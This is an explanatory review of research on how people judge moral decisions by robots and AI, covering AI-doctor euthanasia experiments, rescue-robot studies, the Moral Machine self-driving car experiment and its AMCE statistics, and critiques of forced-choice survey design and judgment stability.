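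*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most of the experiments concern passive euthanasia, or letting a patient die by withholding or withdrawing treatment. In the basic story, set in 2051, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never regain consciousness. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

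In the first experiment, with 628 participants, approval of turning off life support was 0.76 points higher on a seven-point scale when the doctor was human than when it was a robot. Approval of keeping it on did not clearly differ. A Czech version found the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points. A general dislike of robot doctors can't be the whole explanation, because participants judged the robot more harshly than the human for only one of the two decisions.

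The researchers next split the decision so that one agent made a recommendation and another decided. In an English-language experiment, approval of turning off life support was 0.77 points higher for an all-human team than for teams that included a machine. In a Finnish version, the gap was 0.57 points. In a larger study with 1,154 participants, approval fell steadily as machines filled more of the roles. Giving a human the final say, as is often proposed for medical AI, therefore didn't remove the objection.

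### Trouble predicting which decisions

*Innocence over utilitarianism*, the paper on rescue robots, proposes that people object most when a robot makes the worst choice available. In its first study of the sea-rescue story, participants' approval of the robot's choice was 1.01 points higher when it saved the innocent fisherman than when it saved the two drunk motorboaters who had crashed into his boat. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not significant.

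The stories about forced medication and rescue fit the proposal, but the life-support story doesn't. In that story, participants generally preferred turning off the machine that kept Andy alive, yet they judged the robot more harshly for doing so. In the rescue story, the difference between robots and humans was no longer significant in a version with 446 participants and only one drunk motorboater, where either choice saved one life. Nearly everybody preferred to save the innocent fisherman, whether the rescuer was a robot or a human.

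A further experiment by Laakasuo and colleagues makes the pattern harder to explain. The story described the doctor as either working with great precision or making constant mistakes. When both doctors were competent, participants approved about equally of the human and the robot turning off life support, but they now approved more of the human keeping it on, by 0.47 points. If people were reserving the decision to end a life for humans, describing the robot as competent should not have shifted the gap in approval to the decision to prolong one.

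The researchers also tested a scenario with a conscious, dying patient who feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks the doctor for help. According to the abstract, the gap between human and AI doctors disappeared for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator. In the detailed results, it disappeared only for removing the respirator. Participants still preferred the human when the doctor ended the patient's life with drugs, withheld treatment or gave risky pain relief.

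It is uncertain whether removing the respirator is an exception. The estimated gap was 0.29 points, with a confidence interval from -0.11 to 0.70, which includes the average gap of 0.43 across all four procedures. The test of whether the gap varied between procedures was not significant. The patient's own request may well matter, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

A simpler possibility is that people distrust decisions they can't follow. In the last experiment, the AI doctor said either that its method was easy to explain or that it wasn't, and gave its past accuracy as a figure between 77% and 97%. An explainable method raised approval by only 0.21 points, about as much as 12 extra percentage points of accuracy would have. The study had no human doctor for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from opacity.

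Laakasuo and colleagues pooled all their experiments except this last one and found that approval of ending the patient's life was about a third of a standard deviation higher when only humans were involved than when an AI was. This makes it fairly likely that people have this preference when they judge the group's stories, but the pooled result covers only one group's experiments, not the whole field. The group preregistered every study but calls the whole set exploratory because none of its hypotheses "held true consistently".

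### Human-like robots and the people behind them

The way a story describes a robot can change how people judge it. Two of the rescue studies compared a floating drone with an android, a robot that looks human. In the first, the android could think independently, while the drone only followed its programming. Participants' approval of saving the drunk motorboaters was 0.72 points lower when the android did it than when the drone or a human did. The next study swapped the two descriptions, so the drone could think independently and the android only followed its programming. Participants still judged the android harshly, and now judged the drone harshly too. Either a human-like body or a human-like mind seems to have been enough to make their judgments harsher.

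This seems to be the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, since their more capable machines received more human-like judgments. The kind of story may explain the difference. Much of the extra severity towards Alice the machine concerned accidents, and an accident looks more forgivable if the agent seems able to plan and control itself. The lifeguard, however, chooses whom to save, so having an independent mind makes it more responsible for what it does.

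Descriptions can also affect how people judge the humans involved. Earlier research by Stuart and Kneer found that the more participants blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. A company with a faulty product would therefore have some reason to call it autonomous. Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could reword a machine's description to deflect public opinion. Stuart and Kneer hope that the inverse outcome effect will limit this, because people would stop blaming the machine when the harm is real. The evidence for that effect is weak, so I wouldn't rely on it.

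### Why some studies find leniency and others severity

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions about different kinds of behaviour.

| Study | Story | Question | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laakasuo and colleagues | Doctor turns off life support | Approval of the decision | 0.76 points lower (of 7) |
| *Innocence over utilitarianism* | Lifeguard saves two drunk motorboaters | Approval of the decision | Lower, especially for an android |
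| Maninger and Shank | Everyday wrongdoing | Wrongness | 0.15 points lower (of 5) |
| Stuart and Kneer | Fertiliser pollutes groundwater | Wrongness | No clear difference |
| Stuart and Kneer | The same, and people fall ill | Blame | Lower |

The harsher judgments in the table are of decisions that a reasonable person could defend, and the milder ones are mostly of plainly bad conduct. Doubts about a machine's mind could explain both, by making people less willing to approve of a robot that ends life support and less willing to blame a kiosk that insults its customers. Researchers could test this by asking participants to rate both approval and blame for the same story, and by varying how defensible the decision is.

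The results also depend on the human comparison. Maninger and Shank's first study compared new ratings of machines with ratings of humans that other researchers had collected several years earlier, using somewhat different stories. The gap in wrongness was 0.23 points, and betrayal by a human seemed clearly worse than betrayal by a machine. When they collected both sets of ratings together, with closely matched stories, the gap shrank to 0.15 points and the difference for betrayal disappeared. Bigman and Gray's committee is another standard of comparison, since people may expect a group of humans to think things through better than one person would.

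Participants who reject the premise that a robot can do right or wrong tend to make a sample look lenient on a blame scale, but they can make it look harsh on an approval scale. Laakasuo and colleagues measured approval with six statements, three saying that the decision was right and three that it was wrong. A participant who thinks a robot's decision can be neither may strongly disagree with all six. After the researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements, that person's average is 4, the middle of the scale. If most people approve of the decision, this lowers the robot's average, so a refusal to judge the robot looks like a harsher judgment of it.

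## How did the Moral Machine experiment work, and what did it find?

When visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill, they most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries seem to have differed more in the strength of these preferences than in their direction. But the visitors chose to take part, and those who gave demographic details were mostly young, male and educated, so the results are a less reliable guide to any country's public opinion than they appear.

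### A session on the website

Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the MIT Media Lab built the site, which opened in English in June 2016 and offered ten languages by March 2017. The published results cover answers up to December 2017.

In the main part of the site, a visitor sees two drawings of the same stretch of road, where a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed. The car stays on course in one drawing and swerves in the other, and skulls mark whoever will die. In an example from *The Moral Machine experiment*, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor reads "What should the self-driving car do?" and picks one of the two outcomes.

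Visitors can click a button to read a description of the characters, but they can also decide from the pictures alone. The effects were larger among those who read the description, so misreading the pictures probably weakened the results.

After 13 dilemmas, visitors see which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how their priorities compare with other visitors'. They can share this summary on social media, which helps explain how the experiment reached 2.3 million people. They can also fill in an optional survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

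Visitors could play again after seeing their results, and might then have answered differently. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only each person's first complete session, and found effects of similar size in the same directions.

### How the software made the dilemmas

The dilemmas varied nine features. Six concerned the potential victims: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car would save a group by staying on course or swerving, whether the group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

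Each session had two dilemmas about each of the six victim features and one completely random dilemma. To make a gender dilemma, the software chose one to five matched pairs, such as a female athlete and a male athlete, and put the women on one side and the men on the other. For a dilemma about numbers, it made two identical groups and added up to four characters to one of them. It drew these extras from all 20 characters on the site, so the only extra character was sometimes a cat.

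These rules allow about 1.42 million combinations of victims. Each can appear in 18 situations (two options for staying or swerving, times three for passengers and pedestrians, times three for the crossing signals), which gives nearly 26 million dilemmas.

The labels on the results leave out some of these details. The age dilemmas could pair children with adults, adults with elderly people, or children with elderly people, so "sparing the young" means sparing the younger group. An adult man counts as young when he is paired with an elderly one. "Higher status" is even narrower, because the article bases that result on executives and homeless people.

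### How to calculate an AMCE

The researchers measured each preference with an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people spare a group when one of its features changes. For age, the basic formula is:

AMCE = P(spare the group, if young) − P(spare the group, if old)

The researchers found an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young over the old. This would be the result if visitors spared the young group in 74.5% of dilemmas that set young against old and the old group in the other 25.5%, because 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. An AMCE can range from −1 to 1, as *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains, and zero means that the feature has no systematic effect.

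Adding 1 to an AMCE and dividing by 2 gives a share of dilemmas. An AMCE of 0.49 therefore means that people chose the young in about 74.5% of dilemmas, not that 49% of people chose the young.

The word "average" matters because the other features vary at the same time. The full formula calculates the difference separately for each combination of other features, r, and weights it by how often that combination occurs:

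AMCE = Σ [P(spare, if young and r) − P(spare, if old and r)] × P(r)

In an invented example with one other feature, whether the car stays on course or swerves, visitors spare the young group 80% of the time when staying on course saves it and 69% when swerving does. They spare the old group 31% and 20% of the time, respectively. If both situations are equally common, the AMCE for age is (0.80 − 0.31) × ½ + (0.69 − 0.20) × ½ = 0.49. The same four figures give the effect of staying on course, which is 0.11 (0.80 − 0.69 for the young, and 0.31 − 0.20 for the old). Conjoint analysis, the method behind the experiment, is useful because it separates the effects of several features that vary together.

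An AMCE does not measure how many people hold a preference. Visitors spared women in about 56% of gender dilemmas, an AMCE of 0.12. That could happen if everyone leaned slightly towards women, or if 12% of visitors always spared women and the rest spared each sex equally often.

An AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the designers include. In the published data, every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one. The researchers later added a few dilemmas between similar groups, such as women against women, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. For example, if half the young groups faced other young groups, visitors would spare a young group 62.25% of the time instead of 74.5%. The AMCE for age would fall from 0.49 to 0.245, even though visitors' preferences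 had not changed.

### The nine effects

The original article shows the effects mainly in a bar chart. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives all nine effects as numbers, and the last column of the table converts them into shares of dilemmas.

| Preference | AMCE | Share of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
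| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Even the strongest preferences had many exceptions. In about a quarter of the dilemmas about group size, visitors chose to kill the larger group, even though it had the same characters as the smaller group plus at least one more. Some visitors were presumably following another rule, such as protecting people who crossed legally or never swerving.

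The researchers also used the random dilemmas to compare individual characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. The four characters they spared most were a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Criminals ranked below dogs but above cats.

With so many answers, random error is tiny, and the standard error for the age effect is only 0.0008. That rules out a fluke of sampling, but it doesn't show whether the visitors were typical or whether they were offered the right choices. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray argue that visitors seemed to favour unequal treatment because they had no option to treat people equally.

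### Do age, gender, politics or religion matter?

Among the 492,921 visitors who completed the full survey, preferences differed only modestly by background. For each of the nine preferences, the researchers fitted a regression that included age, gender, education, income, politics and religion together, because these characteristics are correlated. For example, the women in the sample were more likely than the men to be young, so a simple comparison of men and women could partly reflect age.

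No respondent characteristic had an effect as large as 0.1. Two of the largest effects were that men were 0.06 less inclined to spare women, and that people one standard deviation more religious were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets.

The units of these figures are unclear. The published article gives them as percentages, while the accepted manuscript of *The Moral Machine experiment* gives the gender effect in percentage points. Either unit would make the effects tiny. But the regressions predict a choice coded as 0 or 1, and in such a model a coefficient of 0.06 normally means six percentage points. If that reading is right, the gap between men and women is small compared with the preference for humans over pets, but not compared with the preference for sparing women, which is only six points from an even split.

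The researchers then compared the average preferences of opposite groups, such as the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents, or people earning less than $10,000 a year and those earning over $80,000. All nine preferences pointed in the same direction in every group. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for instance, but women had the stronger preference.

Differences by politics and religion need slightly more caution because people always took the survey after a set of dilemmas. The researchers acknowledge that deciding who should die may have influenced how people described their beliefs.

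### Three clusters of countries

The site recorded visitors from 233 countries and territories, identified by IP address. For the 130 with at least 100 respondents, the researchers calculated all nine AMCEs and compared them in three steps.

1. They converted each AMCE into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country.
2. They treated the nine z-scores as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between countries.
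3. They started with every country as its own group and repeatedly merged two groups, using a rule called Ward's method that keeps the variation within groups as small as possible.

The resulting family tree groups countries into three main clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin American countries, along with France and some French-influenced territories.

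The Eastern cluster had weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status. The Southern cluster had stronger preferences for sparing both groups, as well as women and fit people, but a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

These comparisons are relative, so a "weak" preference can still be substantial. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which reuses the country data, reports that Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more lives of the 130 countries, with an AMCE of 0.374. That AMCE means Japanese visitors still saved the larger group in about 69% of those dilemmas.

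The clusters reflect real patterns in the answers. When the researchers divided the tree into nine groups, about 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural region in their group, based on the Inglehart–Welzel map of world cultures. That share was far higher than in random groupings. The clusters also changed little when the researchers used answers from people who had relied on the pictures alone, so language doesn't explain them.

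But the borders between the clusters are fairly arbitrary. The nine-group version puts Brazil with Russia and Poland, and France with Hungary and Morocco. On one of the two measures of fit, a different merging rule did better than Ward's method for any number of clusters below ten. Z-scores also put every preference on the same scale, so differences over staying on course, which hardly anyone seems to care about, count as much as differences over saving humans.

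Small samples are another problem. If 100 people in a country each complete one session, they answer about 200 age dilemmas. The country's AMCE for age then has a margin of error of about ±0.12, while most of the national values the researchers plot lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. Chance alone could therefore give the smallest countries different neighbours on the tree, although the position of the United States, with hundreds of thousands of respondents, is secure.

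### What predicts a country's answers?

The researchers also compared countries' preferences with their culture and institutions. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank countries in the same order and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Country measure | Preference | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | The young | 0.43 | 87 |
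| Rule of law | Legal crossers | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Legal crossers | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival | Women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Difference from US answers | 0.49 | 72 |

The individualism score measures how far a culture emphasises the individual over the group, and is based largely on surveys of IBM employees. The researchers suggest that more collectivist cultures respect older people more and are therefore less willing to sacrifice them. They also suggest that people who live with weak institutions see rules broken more often and so judge jaywalkers less severely.

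These explanations are plausible, but the correlations can't confirm them. Rich countries tend to differ from poor ones in many ways, including their laws, schools and roads, and any of these could affect the answers. The researchers ran regressions that controlled for several such factors, but they say they are not trying to identify the ultimate causes.

A pattern among countries may also not hold among the people who live in them. Even if individualistic countries have a stronger preference for saving more lives, the most individualistic Canadians may not have a stronger preference than other Canadians. The survey did not ask visitors how individualistic they were, so its data can't be used to test this.

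The make-up of the samples could even create a correlation. According to the supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment*, for example, wealthier people may be overrepresented among visitors, especially in unequal countries. If so, the link between inequality and sparing executives may partly reflect who found the website rather than what people in unequal societies think.

Countries are also not independent of one another. The more distantly a population is related to that of the United States, the more its answers differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.58), which the researchers take as evidence that shared history shapes moral preferences. Because of this dependence, 87 countries provide less evidence than 87 unrelated cases would, so the very small p-values in the article probably overstate the certainty.

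The researchers say the correlations support the external validity of their platform. The correlations show that people weren't clicking at random and that their answers are connected to real differences between societies, but not that the same people would buy a car that followed their answers or accept its decision after a crash.

### Who took part

Personal details are available for about 586,000 visitors, of whom only 27% were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers argue that this sample resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy group most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That may be true, but the cars also affect pedestrians, who don't get to choose whether the cars near them are self-driving.

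Each country's weight in the "global" averages also depends on how many of its people visited the site, so the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France count for more than some other countries. The researchers considered weighting all countries equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, or weighting them by population, which would let China and India dominate. They conclude that each option is open to criticism.

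To see how much the unusual sample mattered, the researchers reweighted the answers from US survey respondents to match census data. They sorted people into 300 combinations of age, gender, income and education. If a combination made up 2% of the population but only 1% of the sample, each person in it counted twice. No respondents fell into 20 of the combinations, which together made up less than 4% of the census sample.

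Reweighting left the strongest effects almost unchanged. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine, changed direction or rank. The main US results are therefore unlikely to be due only to the sample having too many young men.

The researchers acknowledge that the check has limits. It assumes that a 60-year-old woman who seeks out a website about self-driving car dilemmas thinks like other women of her age, income and education. It also covers only one country, so it can't show that the samples from the other 129 are equally sound.

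### How the researchers said to use the results

The researchers wanted the results to inform decisions about self-driving cars, but they write that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". They offer the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers eventually reject them. In a footnote to the supplement, they add that they do not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should discriminate based on the characters' features.

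Their main example is the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The rules put human life before animal life, as most visitors did, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They also prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. The researchers say that governments that reject the public's preference will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child in such a dilemma. They don't say that Germany should change this rule.

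In other, more ambitious passages, the article says that ethicists' work would be "useless" if citizens disagreed with it and refused to use the cars, and it looks forward to machines that "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community decides on. A reader could easily take this as a proposal to program cars with the results. Paulo and colleagues describe a heated debate over asking laypeople to make such decisions, with objections to both the method and the ethics. Researchers have since used the data in a way the article did not discuss. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores language models by how closely their nine AMCEs match the human ones.

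The researchers also admit that their dilemmas are technologically unrealistic. Each dilemma assumes certainty about who is in front of the car and who will die, whereas a real car would have to act on probabilities. In the accepted manuscript, they add that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people. They present the results as a baseline for measuring that change, and hope that they will prompt governments to hold "inclusive public consultations".

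## Do people's answers change when the question is asked differently?

Yes, sometimes completely. Most people will save women over men if a survey makes them choose, but almost everyone prefers a self-driving car that treats both equally if the survey offers that option. Answers also depend on whether people picture themselves in the car or on the crossing. About one person in seven reverses their verdict on a typical sacrificial dilemma within a week. The preference for saving more lives changes least, though it is weaker when people imagine they would be among the dead.

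### Adding a "treat them equally" option

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the US and the UK, roughly matched to each population by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed three attention checks. They asked separately about eight of the Moral Machine's nine features, leaving out pets. For example, they asked whether self-driving cars should kill children to save elderly people or kill elderly people to save children. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two such options, and let the other 1,223 also say that the car should treat both groups' lives equally.

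When participants had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those also offered equal treatment chose that. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so we can combine the figures. If only 2.1% of people want the car to favour either sex, then at least 85.6% (87.7 minus 2.1) would save women when forced to choose but would prefer the car to ignore gender.

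About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many people or few. People who chose to save more lives may still favor equality, since counting each life equally is a good reason to save five people rather than one.

Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. People in both forced-choice surveys favoured sparing women over men, but the preference was much weaker in the Moral Machine, where visitors spared women in only 56% of gender dilemmas. Those visitors were judging a particular crash, in which the traffic signals and the car's path could also sway them, while Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone.

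### What a forced choice can hide

Suppose 80% of Moral Machine visitors want the car to ignore age, have no way to say so, and answer at random. The other 20% always favour the young. Together they spare the young group 60% of the time (half of the 80%, plus the 20%) and the old group 40% of the time, so the AMCE is 0.2. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that the public mildly prefers to save the young, even though 80% of visitors want the car to ignore age.

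Random answers cancel out, so in this simple case the AMCE is the share of people who always favour the young minus the share who always favour the old. The actual figure was 0.49. If each person counts equally, at least 49% must favour the young when forced to choose, and more if some favour the old or if people merely lean towards the young. Random answering alone can't produce that result. In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues argue that visitors who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it in every dilemma, and that if millions had done so, age would have dropped to the bottom of the nine features.

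But this doesn't show that 49% of people want the rule built into cars. Someone can believe that a car shouldn't guess anyone's age and still choose to save the child when the only alternative is to kill her. The gender results suggest that most people answer this way at least some of the time, using a preference as a tie-breaker when they are forced to choose.

Making age a rule also involves more than using it to break a tie. A manufacturer would have to build a car that sorts pedestrians by age, the car would sometimes get it wrong, and older people would know that every passing car was programmed to give their lives less weight. The Moral Machine's questions covered none of this. Bigman and Gray compare its method to forcing people to choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the respondents wanted cars to discriminate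 by race.

### The trouble with the word "kill"

Awad and colleagues object that the third option was too attractive. The first two options were worded to have the car "kill" somebody, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. If the third had been described, just as accurately, as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", fewer people would probably have chosen it.

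Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues note that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. They attribute the drop to the wording. Some of it could also come from the change of sample, since the second study used Mechanical Turk workers instead of a matched sample from two countries.

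In a third study, 993 people chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is strong evidence that most people don't want a car to use all these personal features together, but neither car suited someone who wanted it to spare children and ignore everything else about the victims.

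Awad and colleagues also published their own data, from a page that Moral Machine visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas. The page had nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. The table compares the most common positions of 585,531 visitors with the most common answers in Bigman and Gray's first study.

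| Preference | AMCE | Most common answer with an equality option | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Not asked | Favours humans |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Save more | Favours more lives |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Equal | Favours the young |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | Equal | Favours legal crossers |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | Equal | Equal |
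| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | Equal | Equal |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Equal | Equal |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Equal | Equal |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | Equal | Equal |

The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at a preference estimated from the choices the visitor had just made, and people often stay close to a starting point. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at visitors who had moved the slider in question, but those visitors had seen the starting point too. The result for status is more convincing, because visitors most often settled on equality even though the sliders started from choices that favoured executives over homeless people.

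The two methods gave different results about age. One survey suggests that most people want cars to ignore age, and another suggests that people want cars to spare the young. The surveys differ in their participants, their wording and what people had done just beforehand, so we don't yet know which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Leaving it to chance, and risk instead of certain death

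"Treat them equally" doesn't fully specify what a self-driving car should do. A car that ignores age could stay in its lane, save the larger group or choose at random. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) equates equal treatment with choosing at random. In the study, 217 university students discussed whether a self-driving car should put passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. They talked online in groups of three, some of which included an AI posing as a person. Their final choices depended mainly on their initial ones, which suggests that a short discussion doesn't easily change such views. This result isn't evidence that the students who chose equality wanted the car to choose at random.

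The difference matters when the groups are unequal in size. With five people on one side and one on the other, a coin toss gives each of the six a 50% chance of survival. Always saving the larger group gives a five-in-six chance to someone who doesn't yet know which of the six they will be. Both policies treat people equally in some sense, so we can't tell from a single "equal" option which one a respondent has in mind.

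Like the Moral Machine, most of these surveys also present it as certain who will die. Bonnefon and colleagues accept in their review that more realistic scenarios would have varied the chance of a collision, citing a 2022 paper by Krügel and Uhl. They give the example of a self-driving car travelling between a cyclist and a truck. Moving slightly to one side makes one road user safer and the other less safe, whether or not anyone crashes.

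An engineer can't work out from answers about certain death how to weigh one person's risk against another's. Suppose one path carries a 10% chance of killing a child and the other a 30% chance of killing an elderly man. Someone who always saves the child in a forced choice between certain deaths has shown that they value the child's life more, but not how much more. On a simple calculation of expected harm, they should choose the second path only if the child's life counts more than three times as much to them as the man's.

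*Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) cites a defence of dilemmas by Bonnefon and his co-authors, who see them as representing conflicts that emerge over many journeys. For example, would it be acceptable if self-driving cars harmed fewer people overall but a larger share of the victims were pedestrians? This is a good survey question, but researchers would do better to ask it directly, because someone could accept that trade-off for a whole country and still refuse to sacrifice the pedestrian in a single crash.

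### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The best-known example is a 2016 paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. As Kallioinen and colleagues summarise it, people thought it more morally acceptable for a self-driving car to endanger fewer lives, even if that meant harming its occupants, but they preferred to buy a car that would protect its occupants.

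Survey participants may give different answers about how cars should behave in general and which car they want for themselves. Readers often take this difference as a gap between what people say and what they do, but the survey records only stated judgments, not purchases. The two answers are also compatible, because a person can, like many taxpayers, support a rule that everyone must follow while hoping to be the exception.

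A company that asks which car is more moral may build one that few people choose. If it asks what customers would buy instead, it may build one that they would condemn if someone else owned it. Kallioinen and colleagues mention a suggestion by Martin and co-authors that the gap between the two answers might close if people explicitly considered the situation as both an occupant and a pedestrian.

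Sometimes the answers differ even when the questions should be equivalent. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants and found that which of two acts people judge more moral can reverse when researchers ask for the judgment differently. Psychologists had already found such reversals in consumer choices. The moral reversals are more troubling than the gap between approving and buying, because a difference in participants' interests can't explain them.

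### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Kallioinen and colleagues tested the effect of viewpoint by putting 184 German speakers in a virtual street. Each participant saw every scene from the same position, as a passenger, an observer, or a pedestrian in the smaller or larger of two groups. The car either had a human driver or was labelled as self-driving. It veered towards one of the groups, and the animation stopped just before impact. After watching both outcomes, participants chose the more acceptable one.

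People who saw the scene as pedestrians preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than themselves. But they showed no such tendency when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians, so simple self-interest doesn't explain the result. They may have felt that the occupants had accepted a risk by getting into the car. Similarly, under the German ethics commission's rules, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The virtual-reality study had about 23 participants for each combination of viewpoint and driver, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. The researchers also ran a second study with simpler animations, and they describe their overall evidence as an indication that viewpoint matters in some situations.

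Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found a stronger effect in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. In four experiments, answers differed greatly between passengers, pedestrians and observers. People tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly save more lives, although they became more willing to save the larger group as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants were answering to look good.

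Time pressure also affects people's answers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions. Participants who decided intuitively were more likely to sacrifice the passenger instead of the pedestrian, while those with time to deliberate gave more weight to the number of lives. When the researchers drew attention to one viewpoint, participants tended to save whoever held it. Asking them to think as observers didn't necessarily remove the bias, so researchers can't assume that an onlooker's answer is neutral.

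This makes the Moral Machine's weak preference for pedestrians over passengers hard to interpret. An AMCE of 0.10 could mean people care little about the difference, or that the preferences of visitors who imagined themselves on the crossing nearly cancelled out the preferences of those who imagined themselves in the car. Asking experts doesn't remove the problem. According to the review by Bonnefon and colleagues, experts from the self-driving-car industry favor saving passengers more strongly than the general population does, perhaps because passengers are their customers.

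### Asking the same person twice

A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 mostly British participants six sacrificial dilemmas and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the agent should cause one death to save five lives. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed.

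On average, 14% of participants switched sides between the two sessions, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas, and 54% of participants switched on at least one. The average switch covered 3.6 of the six possible points, which is more than a slight shift around the midpoint. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

Most of these changes don't look like people changing their minds for a good reason. When the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third session, those who had switched once were more likely to switch again. Only about 19% of the switches came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. Attention also varies from week to week. The researchers excluded 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second session because they failed an attention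 check.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a task closer to the Moral Machine's. They described two kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs were repeated. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people almost always gave the same answer each time. For the three controversial pairs in the larger study of 52 participants, people gave an answer other than their usual one 12% to 14% of the time.

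How often people depart from their usual answer is a different measure from how often they reverse between two occasions, and it gives a lower number. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers drawn at random will differ 36% of the time. When I convert the averages for the controversial pairs, allowing for how much participants varied, two answers from the same person would differ roughly 17% to 20% of the time, which is near the top of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's range.

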